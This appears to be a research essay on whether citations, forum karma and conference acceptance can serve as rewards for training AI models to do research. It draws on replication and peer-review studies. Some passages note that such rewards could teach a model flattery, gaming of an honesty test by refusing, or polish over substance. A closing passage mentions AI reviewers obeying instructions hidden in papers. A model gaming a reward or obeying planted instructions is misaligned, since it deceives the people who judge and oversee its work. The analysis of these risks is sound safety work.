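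The experts may have agreed with the citation counts because they had looked at them. Conference reviewers score a paper before anyone has cited it, but REF panels scored papers that had been out for years. Eleven of the 34 panels, including physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and computer science, could consult citation data when their members disagreed. In 2014, the computer science panel, Sub-panel 11, wanted Google Scholar counts as well as the official data, but the REF organisers could not agree a suitable way to get them in bulk. *Do they agree?* (2015) disputes an earlier finding of close agreement in an Italian assessment, where reviewers could also draw on citation data.

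Copying can't fully explain the correlation, though. The mathematics panel did not use citation data, but its scores still correlated with citations at 0.35. Individual members may have looked up citation counts on their own, but probably not for enough papers to produce the whole correlation.

Experts and citing authors could also share a bias, such as a preference for famous journals. The word "we" appeared in the title, abstract or keywords of over 72% of 4* articles but under 44% of 1* or 2* articles, and Thelwall and colleagues suspect this reflects the house style of prestigious journals. REF rules required panels to ignore where an article appeared. They seem to have mostly done so, since two articles from the same journal got the same score only 49% of the time, not much above the 39% expected by chance. But that comparison would not reveal a bias towards a fashionable topic or a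 well-known laboratory.

There is a good case that citations contain information about quality. Citation counts correlate positively with panel scores in every field, across nearly the whole range of counts, and even where the panel had no citation data. The REF understates this correlation because academics submitted only their best work, which restricted the range of quality. Where citations and panels disagree, the panels are not always right. Two panel members with hundreds of papers to score may miss a flaw or a use that becomes obvious to people who later build on the paper.

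Citations can be informative and still be a bad reward if some of their error is systematic, and the results for mathematics suggest that it may be. The REF articles had also all passed journal review, so the correlations are little evidence about work that doesn't pass, which would include most of what a model writes early in training. I expect citations to help tell weak research from strong on average, but to be unreliable for choosing between two competent papers.

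### Forum karma and later votes

Forum posts rarely collect formal citations, so karma is the nearest equivalent for alignment research published on forums. On LessWrong, a discussion site where posts from the Alignment Forum also appear, readers can cast a normal or a strong vote for or against a post. The weight of a strong vote grows with the voter's own karma, on a roughly logarithmic scale. The EA Forum, the main forum of the effective altruism movement, works in much the same way, and a strong vote from an established user can count for 9 points, as much as nine single-point votes from newcomers. The displayed total is a net figure, so a post with 50 points for and 30 against looks the same as one with 20 for and none against.

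EA Forum users disagree about whether weighting votes helps. The post *Revisiting the karma system* argues that it lets a few people decide what everyone sees, which encourages groupthink, and that karma inflates over time, so recent posts get more of it. In the comments, one user wanted even larger differences in voting power, because the views of the best-informed users are the most informative. Both could be right, since weighting may bring karma closer to expert opinion while making it depend more on the tastes of a few experts. Inflation is easier to deal with, since a developer could compare posts only with others from the same months.

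LessWrong also holds an annual review, in which users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, discuss them and vote on which have held up. This is the closest thing the alignment community has to the REF, and it lets us compare first impressions of a post with later judgement.

The LessWrong review provides only limited evidence. After the first review, of 2018 posts, LessWrong users calculated a correlation of 0.36 between a post's karma and its review votes. Excluding one post that voters had marked down because of its author raised the figure to 0.43. The vote included only about 74 posts, so the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.54. The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and then became much looser. One suggested reason is that popular posts attract karma votes because they are already popular. Another is that until June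 2018 every karma vote counted at the voter's full strength.

The correlation between karma and review votes is biased in both directions. Posts needed nominations to reach the vote, which narrows the range of quality and lowers the correlation. But people vote for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts with high karma, which raises the correlation. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review, so many of the judges had probably contributed to the posts' original karma. By contrast, the members of a REF panel are different people from the authors who cite a paper.

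There is even less evidence about EA Forum karma. *Improving Karma* compares karma with the forum's Decade Review, in which any user could give older posts between −9 and +9 points. Its author thinks karma does okay but calls the analysis mediocre and possibly wrong. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compares karma with one evaluator's estimates of the impact of ten posts, all of which had won a forum prize. With only ten posts, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to differ significantly from zero.

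Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get*, looked at posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, using EA Forum karma as a stand-in for quality. Posts about AI safety did better on LessWrong than posts about other causes. Among the AI safety posts, LessWrong karma rose fastest with EA Forum karma for posts about risks, predictions, stories and hypothetical scenarios. Because the measure of quality was itself karma, these results show how the two audiences differ but not which has better judgement.

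Karma also depends on how many people can enjoy a post. A scenario about the future has thousands of potential voters, while a proof about a training algorithm may have fifty readers who can follow it. On the EA Forum, a comment's karma is also strongly related to how much readers agree with it, even though they can vote on usefulness and agreement separately. That may be because correct comments tend to be useful, or because people find it hard to see the value in a comment they disagree with. In either case, a model trained on karma would be rewarded for telling readers what they already believe.

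## Citations compared with replication results

Replication results can help show whether citations track correctness, which the REF's combined scores can't. If other researchers repeat a study with new data and the effect disappears, the original finding was probably wrong or at least overstated. Several large social science projects have now repeated enough studies to compare replication results with citation counts.

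### The citation gap

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, combined three replication projects, which repeated 100 psychology studies, 18 economics experiments, and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 39% of the psychology studies, 61% of the economics studies and 62% of the *Nature* and *Science* studies replicated.

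Serra-Garcia and Gneezy analysed 80 of these papers, 41 from psychology and all 39 from the other two projects. They chose papers for which experts had bet on the outcome in a prediction market before the replication. Half of the 80 replicated. They took each paper's citations up to the end of 2019 from Google Scholar and adjusted for which project the paper came from, because papers in *Nature* and *Science* are cited more than papers in psychology journals.

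On average, the papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more per year. For comparison, a typical recent paper in *Nature* or *Science* received around 40 citations a year, and one in the leading economics or psychology journals received 3 to 10.

Press reports misstated these numbers. Papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations than papers that replicated, but UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, said they are "cited 153 times more". If that were true, papers that fail would have about 46,000 citations each when papers that replicate had 300. The mistake probably comes from the paper's own phrase "cited 153 times less". In a blog post with the same title as the study, *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the figure is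 a difference and would be clearer as a ratio. The average paper in the study's data had 438 citations, so the ratio is roughly 1.4.

The gap was largest in *Nature* and *Science*. The press release put it at "300 times more", which should again be read as about 300 more citations in total. Times Higher Education reported a gap of 38 to 44 citations a year for these journals, but those are the journals' impact factors, which Serra-Garcia and Gneezy quoted for comparison. The gap did not differ significantly between the three projects.

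Papers that failed to replicate were still cited more than papers that replicated after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy checked about 2,000 later papers that cited a failed finding, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. The share was 15% for *Nature* and *Science*, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

Giving more weight to citations from influential papers would have made almost no difference to this problem. Papers that cited a failed finding had 25.6 citations of their own on average, and papers that cited a successful one had 23.7.

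### Why interesting findings might be less reliable

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. This could make highly cited work less reliable even if nobody prefers false results.

Suppose researchers submit 400 papers, 200 interesting and 200 routine. In each group, half the papers have strong evidence and half have weak evidence. Findings with strong evidence replicate 80% of the time and those with weak evidence 30% of the time. An interesting paper gets 60 citations a year and a routine one gets 30, whether or not the finding is true. Among all 400 submissions, the papers that would replicate and the papers that would fail both average 45 citations a year, so citations don't help predict which findings would replicate.

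Now suppose that reviewers accept every interesting paper, but accept a routine paper only if its evidence is strong.

| Accepted papers | Would replicate | Would fail | Citations a year for each paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 interesting | 110 | 90 | 60 |
| 100 routine | 80 | 20 | 30 |

The accepted papers that fail to replicate average about 55 citations a year, compared with about 47 for those that replicate. The gap appears because the reviewers rejected the routine papers with weak evidence, which had few citations and often failed to replicate.

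The prediction markets give this explanation some support. Experts bet against many of the findings that later failed to replicate, and the papers they doubted had more citations. Experts could therefore tell that these results were shaky, yet journals published them. However, a market pools many people's judgement, which may reveal problems that two or three reviewers miss. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also had no data on rejected papers, and they say they cannot test whether interest led reviewers to accept weaker papers.

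A reader of Gelman's blog offered the simpler explanation that surprising results attract more attention and are also more likely to be flukes. Suppose that studies report an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 5% of the time when it isn't. If half of the hypotheses tested are true, 94% of the positive results are real. If the hypotheses are surprising and only a tenth are true, the share falls to 64%. Even if reviewers applied the same standard to every paper, a larger share of the surprising published results would be false.

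If lenient reviewers cause the whole gap, it should disappear in a model's unreviewed output, and a citation reward would neither favour nor penalise reliable claims. If the gap arises because surprising claims attract citations, a citation reward would push the model towards claims that are more likely to be false, even without reviewers. In either case, the reward would give the model no incentive to check its results.

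### How solid the gap is

The three projects drew on experimental papers from set journals and years, so a link between citations and failure is unlikely to come from replicators deliberately picking famous findings that look doubtful. The small number of papers is a more serious problem. Only eight of the *Nature* and *Science* papers failed to replicate, so one paper with 2,400 extra citations would raise their average by 300.

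Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed the data and objected to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's use of Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. The counts had a mean of 438 and a variance of 504,639, a standard deviation of about 710. With that much spread, chance alone would often produce a gap of about 160 citations between two groups of 40 papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's analysis is better than this rough comparison suggests, since it adjusts for the project and uses standard errors that allow for extra variance. They also got similar results from dozens of other versions of the model. Still, a few heavily cited papers can strongly affect an average like this one.

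None of Raff's first regressions showed that papers that fail to replicate get more citations, and some showed the opposite. This is weak evidence against the gap because the regressions pooled the fields. *Nature* and *Science* papers have more citations than psychology papers and also replicated more often, so pooling makes replicable papers look better cited. Raff also used 139 papers and could not work out how the original study arrived at 80. The difference is probably because the 139 include all 100 psychology studies, not only those with prediction markets.

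Raff then built a model that estimates the relationship separately for each field and follows citations year by year. The model showed no relationship in psychology, economics or the social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. With only 18 economics papers and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*, Raff could easily have missed a moderate gap in those two groups. In medicine, which Raff added, papers that replicated had more citations.

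Psychology has the most data and shows the least sign of a citation gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the difference is small and not significant in the psychology project alone, so much of their evidence seems to come from the other 39 papers. Ruben Arslan's blog post *Revised* (2019) compares citations for 99 of the psychology studies and finds a difference of only 0.4% between those that replicated and those that didn't. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third fewer citations for the replicated studies to about half more, which is just wide enough to include the failed studies being cited 1.4 times as often.

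Medians are less sensitive than means to a few highly cited papers. *We're showing all our dirty laundry*, a data journalism project, matched a larger database of replications to Google Scholar. Papers whose replications had all succeeded had a median of 205 citations, compared with 201 for papers with at least one failed replication.

In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) avoided the problem of small samples by using a machine learning model to estimate replicability instead of testing it. They estimated how likely each of 14,126 papers was to replicate, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published over twenty years. A paper's citations were unrelated to its estimated chance of replicating. Its authors' total citations and number of publications were positively related to that chance, and media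 attention was negatively related to it. The result for media attention is a reason not to use altmetrics as a reward.

These results depend on how good the model's estimates are. If the model misses most of what makes a finding replicate, citations could be related to true replicability but not to the estimates. A more recent project gives some reason to doubt such models.

### SCORE

The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, is the largest study so far of whether findings in the social and behavioural sciences hold up. It involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Its main replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), covers 164 papers from 54 journals. About 49% replicated by the usual test of statistical significance. The median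 effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

Tyner and colleagues did not test whether citations predict replication, so SCORE's main result neither confirms nor refutes the citation gap. They applied thirteen definitions of success to the same replications, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Two definitions typically correlated at about 0.5. Every study that sorts papers into "replicated" and "failed" therefore uses a noisy label, which makes any real relationship with citations harder to detect. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result also weakened when they replaced the yes-or-no label with the size of the replicated effect. A paper whose effect replicated in full had 85 fewer citations than one whose effect vanished, and this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

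SCORE also tested findings for reproducibility, by repeating the original analysis on the original data, and for robustness, by trying reasonable alternative analyses of that data. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues found that the correlations between replicability, reproducibility and robustness ranged only from −0.23 to 0.30. One of these correlations is probably distorted, because the choice of papers for robustness tests depended partly on whether their results had reproduced. Even so, if the direct tests of a finding agree this little, a citation count can't be a good substitute for all of them.

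Experts who read the claims did much better than chance at predicting which would replicate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of forecasters were 76% and 78% accurate on their best measures, for a set of claims of which about half replicated. Expert forecasts look more promising than citations for rewarding correctness, and they are available before anyone has cited the paper.

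Three automated systems tested in SCORE could not consistently predict replication. This is a reason to doubt Youyou, Yang and Uzzi's estimates, although their model was different. SCORE began in 2019, so its results are weak evidence of what current language models could do.

### Citations after a failed replication

A citation reward would be safer if researchers stopped citing findings that turned out to be wrong, because the developer could then wait for the correction. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) looked for such corrections in four cases where a very large replication contradicted a well-known psychology finding.

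One finding was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. The classic 1998 study had 67 participants and reported a very large effect, with group averages about two standard deviations apart. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested a computer-based version on 2,141 people and found an effect close to zero. Before the replication, 79% of papers citing the classic study were favourable to it. By 2019 the share was 77%, and only about a fifth of citing papers mentioned the replication.

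Citations showed more correction for facial feedback, the idea that people's expressions influence their emotions. Yearly citations to the original study fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, and the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%.

Some of the continued support was reasoned disagreement. In 60 instances across the four cases, a paper cited the replication and still cited the original favourably. In about half of them, the authors gave an argument for doing so, usually that the replication had differed from the original in some important way. But most papers that cited the classic studies of ego depletion and facial feedback did not mention the replication.

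Larger studies give a better picture of what usually happens than these four cases, and they find only a modest decline in citations after a failed replication. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 papers from 2008 whose replications were published in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original papers also cited the replication attempt. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) also found little evidence that citations changed in response to 95 replications from the same project.

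In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with a forecast of what it would have received otherwise, based on how citations to such papers normally change with age. Citations were 14% lower on average, a drop from about 24 to 21 a year, and the effect grew over time. This is compatible with von Hippel's result, which came from a sample too small to measure a decline of this size reliably. Some of the decline may be due to growing doubts about older methods in psychology, which would have reduced citations to these papers anyway.

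A 14% loss of citations hardly changes a reward. On a log scale, it is about a fifth of the difference between 10 and 20 citations, so a widely cited false finding would still score far above a rarely cited true one. Retraction has a clearer effect on citations than a failed replication, but a developer can't count on either happening. The SCORE programme didn't attempt to replicate most of the papers in its original sample, because replications take money, time and researchers with the right expertise.

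### Machine learning

The pattern may be different in machine learning. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), a review of the field, notes that very few studies have looked at incentives for rigour. The most direct evidence is Raff's analysis of machine learning papers whose experiments Raff had earlier tried to reproduce, including nearly 100 where the attempt failed. Papers that Raff could reproduce received citations at a higher rate, as did papers that shared code and papers with more references per page. The reproducible papers were also more likely to have citations that multiplied rapidly for years.

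One plausible reason for the difference is that machine learning researchers often run the methods they cite, either as a starting point for their own work or as a baseline to beat, so a method that doesn't work will lose users. A psychologist, by contrast, can cite a finding in an introduction without testing it.

However, the evidence is thin. Raff chose many of the papers out of personal interest, and one person's failure to reproduce a paper doesn't show that it is wrong, which is partly why Raff initially withheld the titles. The correlation also doesn't show that reproducibility causes citations, because careful authors may also write more clearly or choose better problems. The review cites Raff's study and a later one by Obadage, Rajtmajer and Wu (2024) as evidence that citations are related to code sharing and replication.

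A reproducible result can also be wrong. In SCORE's reproducibility tests, researchers at least approximately recovered the published result for 91% of papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38% of those whose dataset they had to rebuild from public sources. As Raff points out, shared code makes it easier to get the same numbers again, even from a flawed experiment. For example, if a language model can pass an honesty test by refusing to answer difficult questions, every laboratory that runs the test will get the same misleading score, and the paper that introduced the test will look reproducible.

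If citations are linked to reliability in machine learning because people try out the methods, a reward model may not benefit from that link. A model that predicts citations from the text of an idea can learn which kinds of ideas tended to work when other people tried them, but it can't test whether a new idea works.

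## Conference acceptance: what duplicate reviews show

Machine learning conferences decide on a paper within about four months, which makes acceptance a much faster reward than citations. But acceptance is reliable only if another group of experts would usually make the same decision. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has tested this twice by sending the same papers to two separate committees.

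### How a conference decides

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the fairly typical review process at NeurIPS 2021. Authors submitted anonymous papers in May. At least three reviewers read almost every paper, commented on its originality, quality, clarity and significance, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Authors replied in August, and the reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, recommended a decision. Senior area chairs compared these recommendations to keep standards consistent, and the programme chairs made the final decisions in September. They accepted 2,334 of 9,122 submissions, most as posters and a few as spotlights or talks.

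Review scores only partly determine whether a paper is accepted. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the programme depends largely on area chairs' judgement about how to combine the reviews.

### The two NeurIPS experiments

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two committees review each one independently. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with about five times as many papers.

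| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26% | 23% |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both had decided at random | 39% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same, if both had decided at random | 74% | 77% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

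The 23% disagreement rate understates how often the committees disagreed about accepted papers, because most of their agreement was about papers to reject. In 2021, one set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. Each of the 203 disputed papers accounts for exactly one of them, so 203/401, or 51%, of the acceptances went to papers that the other committee rejected. In general, this share is d/(2a), where d is the disagreement rate and a is the average acceptance rate. Here it is 0.230/(2 × 0.227).

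Two committees that each independently accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on 35% of all papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. The 2014 result is less certain because the committees accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 62% of the papers accepted by the first.

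The 2021 experiment may slightly overstate how random the decisions are, because some authors wrote detailed replies only for the copy with the better scores. But it also counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Huang (2026) calculates in *The Review Lottery* that the disagreement rate rises to 26.6% without those papers. The share of disputed acceptances is still 51%.

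Selection for a talk or spotlight is a much less reliable label than acceptance. In 2021, one committee selected 29 of the duplicated papers and the other selected 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

### Why reviewers disagree

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper was borderline. In another 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

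Reviewers also notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) split the 2021 reviews into individual claims and found that the other committee had raised only 34% of them. It estimates that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a large pool of reviewers would find. A language model judged that the reviewed paper clearly refuted 18% of the concrete claims. The model checked the claims against the final version, which authors could have corrected after review, so some of those criticisms may have been fair when they were written.

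Cortes and Lawrence treat each score as the sum of the merit all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With leniency removed, the variance was 1.28 for merit and 1.27 for personal opinion, so they conclude that half of the remaining variation in scores is subjective.

Probably more than half of the variation in scores is personal to the reviewer. If the split were even, the average scores of two three-person committees would correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence compare 0.55 with a prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for single reviews, not committee averages. A correlation of 0.55 between committee averages implies a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviews from different committees, so roughly 70% of the variation is personal to the reviewer.

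Discussion within a committee may explain the difference, because reviewers who read each other's comments move closer together. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, measured this effect using the public reviews of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. Among 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before the authors' replies and discussion to 0.33 afterwards. But at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. A developer who judges reliability by how closely one committee's final scores agree will therefore overestimate how well a second committee would agree with the first.

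Better reviewing may not remove all the disagreement. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, co-authors ranked their joint papers differently about a third of the time, which is as often as two measures with a correlation of 0.5 would disagree.

### Review scores and later citations

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals, and found a correlation of 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

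Presentation at NeurIPS probably brings a paper extra citations, so pooling accepted and rejected papers would make the review scores look more predictive than they are. The analysis therefore keeps the two groups separate.

Restriction of range explains part of the difference between the groups. The accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, so the standard deviation of their scores is about 0.49 times that of all submissions. For rejected papers, the ratio is about 0.73. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.29, the formula given earlier would give 0.22 among rejected papers, as observed, and 0.15 among accepted ones. Selection therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.17 drop, or slightly less if area chairs often departed from the scores. The rest could be chance, since 0.15 is only two standard errors above the observed value, or reviewers may be worse at ranking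 strong papers.

A larger dataset suggests that the correlation among accepted papers is small but real. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) uses the papers on OpenReview, the website where many machine learning conferences run their reviewing. For accepted papers with at least one citation, it correlates average review scores with the logarithm of citations per month. The table also shows the share of pairs that scores and citations would rank in the same order, calculated with the earlier conversion.

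| Papers | Correlation | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 0.05 | 52% |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 0.22 | 57% |
| NeurIPS 2021 and 2022, accepted | 0.085 | 53% |
| NeurIPS 2023, accepted | 0.10 | 53% |
| ICLR 2018 to 2023, accepted | 0.12 to 0.19 | 54% to 56% |
| All OpenReview venues, accepted | 0.19 | 56% |

The recent NeurIPS correlations, based on more than 2,000 papers a year, are clearly above zero. The 2014 sample of 414 papers was too small to detect a correlation of that size. If NeurIPS accepts the top quarter of submissions by score, a correlation of 0.09 among accepted papers corresponds to about 0.18 among all submissions. At that level, the two measures rank only 56% of pairs of papers in the same order.

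Either measure could be responsible for these low figures. Hoepner and colleagues point out that some topics attract more citations regardless of quality. When they split ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others.

Answers to other questions on the 2014 review form predicted citations better than the overall score did. Reviewers' ratings of whether a paper could have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with its citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and also get cited more.

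### More submissions

NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, up from 9,122 in 2021 (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). AAAI, a broader AI conference, received nearly 29,000 for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

A conference can grow without its decisions becoming more random. NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between its two experiments, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that disagreement had increased. Huang, writing in October 2026, calls the two experiments the only direct measurements of this disagreement, so evidence about the years since 2021 comes from statistical models of public reviews.

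Huang fitted such a model to final ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and simulated two committees for each paper. The committees disagreed on about 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The model probably understates the disagreement, because it predicted 21.9% for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, while the observed rate was 26.6%.

But first-round ratings have become less informative. Between ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2027, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458, and Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In their simulations, a paper that belongs in the top tenth was rejected 13% of the time in 2023 and 25% of the time in 2027. They base where a paper belongs on what many reviewers would agree on, so the simulations can't reveal mistakes that most reviewers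 share.

At least up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, so careless reviewing does not seem to be the cause. But different papers' ratings had moved closer together, and clear accepts fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of ratings. The new submissions may have been mostly middling, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give top scores. Similar ideas from one model would also be hard to tell apart in a training run.

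In the simulations, the share of accepted ICLR papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points in 2027. That year, ICLR had about three reviews per paper instead of about four, and it cut its rating scale from six levels to four. These two changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points. Acceptance decisions used as training labels are therefore likely to carry different amounts of information in different years.

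### AI-written reviews

Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-written (cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, 2026).

Scores in AI reviews predict the final decision less well than scores in human reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares the two on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time, with ties counted as half. With all the reviews combined, the figure was 88%, so the AI reviews added some information. But area chairs may have ignored reviews that looked AI-written, which would make AI scores seem less informative than they are.

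Letting reviewers use AI seems to have made little difference so far. At ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited use. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI assistance.

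Replacing human reviewers with AI could make acceptance look more reliable. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models disagreed with each other less than the NeurIPS committees did. But Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong, as when two committees both choose papers by their number of references. If AI reviewers all miss the same kind of flaw, or follow instructions that an author has hidden in the paper, adding more of them won't correct the error.

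AI reviews may still become better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles beat unusually good human reviews on every measure they could construct. This is evidence about the quality of the reviews, not about whether the scores would rank papers correctly.

### What one decision is worth

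At NeurIPS 2021, a second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first had accepted and 15% of those it had rejected. One committee's acceptance therefore helps predict another's decision, but the second committee is still about as likely to reject an accepted paper as to accept it.

Suppose that merit (the judgement reviewers share) and committees' opinions are jointly normal. With the 2021 level of agreement, an accepted paper would have more merit than a rejected one in about 87% of pairs. But only 35% of random pairs contain one of each, and accept/reject decisions can't rank the rest. With random guesses for those, one decision per paper would order about 63% of all pairs correctly, the same as a score that correlates with merit at 0.4.

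The scores behind the decision contain more information. If two single reviews correlate at ρ, the average of k independent reviews correlates with merit at √(kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)). Converted to pairs in the correct order, this gives:

| Reviews averaged | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.29, as in the NeurIPS experiments | 68% | 77% | 84% | 89% |
| ρ = 0.19, as at ICLR 2027 | 64% | 72% | 80% | 86% |

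Reducing three NeurIPS scores to a yes or no thus loses about half of their advantage over guessing. Going from one review to three helps about as much as going from three to between eight and twenty. In simulations of NeurIPS, Arbuzov and colleagues found that using eight reviews per paper instead of three would raise the acceptance rate of papers ranked in the top 10% but below the top 3% from 74% to 90%, and would take nearly three times as much reviewing work.

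Randomness in acceptance decisions is a smaller problem for a reward model than for an author, because random errors largely cancel out in training. Errors that reviewers share matter more, such as favouring famous authors whom they recognise despite anonymous review.

Reviewers also often fail to check details. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the AI detection company GPTZero found invented references in 51 of 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. An invented reference doesn't make a result wrong, but references are easier to check than proofs or experiments.

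Presentation is another likely source of shared error. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) analyses ICLR papers from 2024 to 2026, whose reviewers scored presentation and contribution separately. With the other scores held constant, presentation predicted acceptance about a third as strongly as contribution. Clear writing helps readers, and the analysis doesn't show that good presentation causes acceptance. But a language model can improve a paper's presentation much more easily than its contribution, so training on acceptance could reward better presentation before better contributions.

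## Why papers are cited: evidence from citation texts and surveys

Review scores predict citations only weakly, and one reason is that researchers cite papers for many purposes. Suppose Rivera publishes a method for detecting when a language model lies, and three later papers mention it:

- "We train our monitor with Rivera's method, which we extend to longer conversations."
- "Rivera reports that the method catches 90% of lies, but it caught almost none in our tests."
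- "Many researchers have studied lie detection, including Abel, Brandt, Cho, Diaz, Eze, Fox, Gupta, Hale, Ito, Jansen and Rivera."

Each sentence adds one to Rivera's citation count, although one author built on the method, another found that it failed, and a third may not have read the paper. Researchers have estimated how common such cases are by reading the text around citations and by surveying citing authors.

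### Sorting citations by purpose

*Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (Moravcsik and Murugesan, 1975) presents an influential early scheme for classifying citations. Moravcsik and Murugesan asked whether the citing paper needs the cited work or makes a perfunctory mention of it, only to acknowledge that others have studied the subject. They also asked whether the citing paper takes an idea or a tool from the cited work, whether it builds on that work or offers an alternative, and whether it agrees with it. In *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (Murugesan and Moravcsik, 1978), they tested whether the scheme gives reproducible results and applied it to several branches of theoretical physics.

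*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) sorts 1,969 citations in natural language processing into seven categories. It also labels each citation as either essential to understanding the citing paper's contribution or only placing that paper among other work.

| Purpose of the citation | Share of citations | Of these, essential |
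|---|---|---|
| Gives background | 52% | 0% |
| Uses data or methods | 19% | 98% |
| Compares or contrasts | 17% | 23% |
| Motivates the work | 5% | 7% |
| Suggests future work | 3% | 0% |
| Continues the authors' own earlier work | 3% | 90% |
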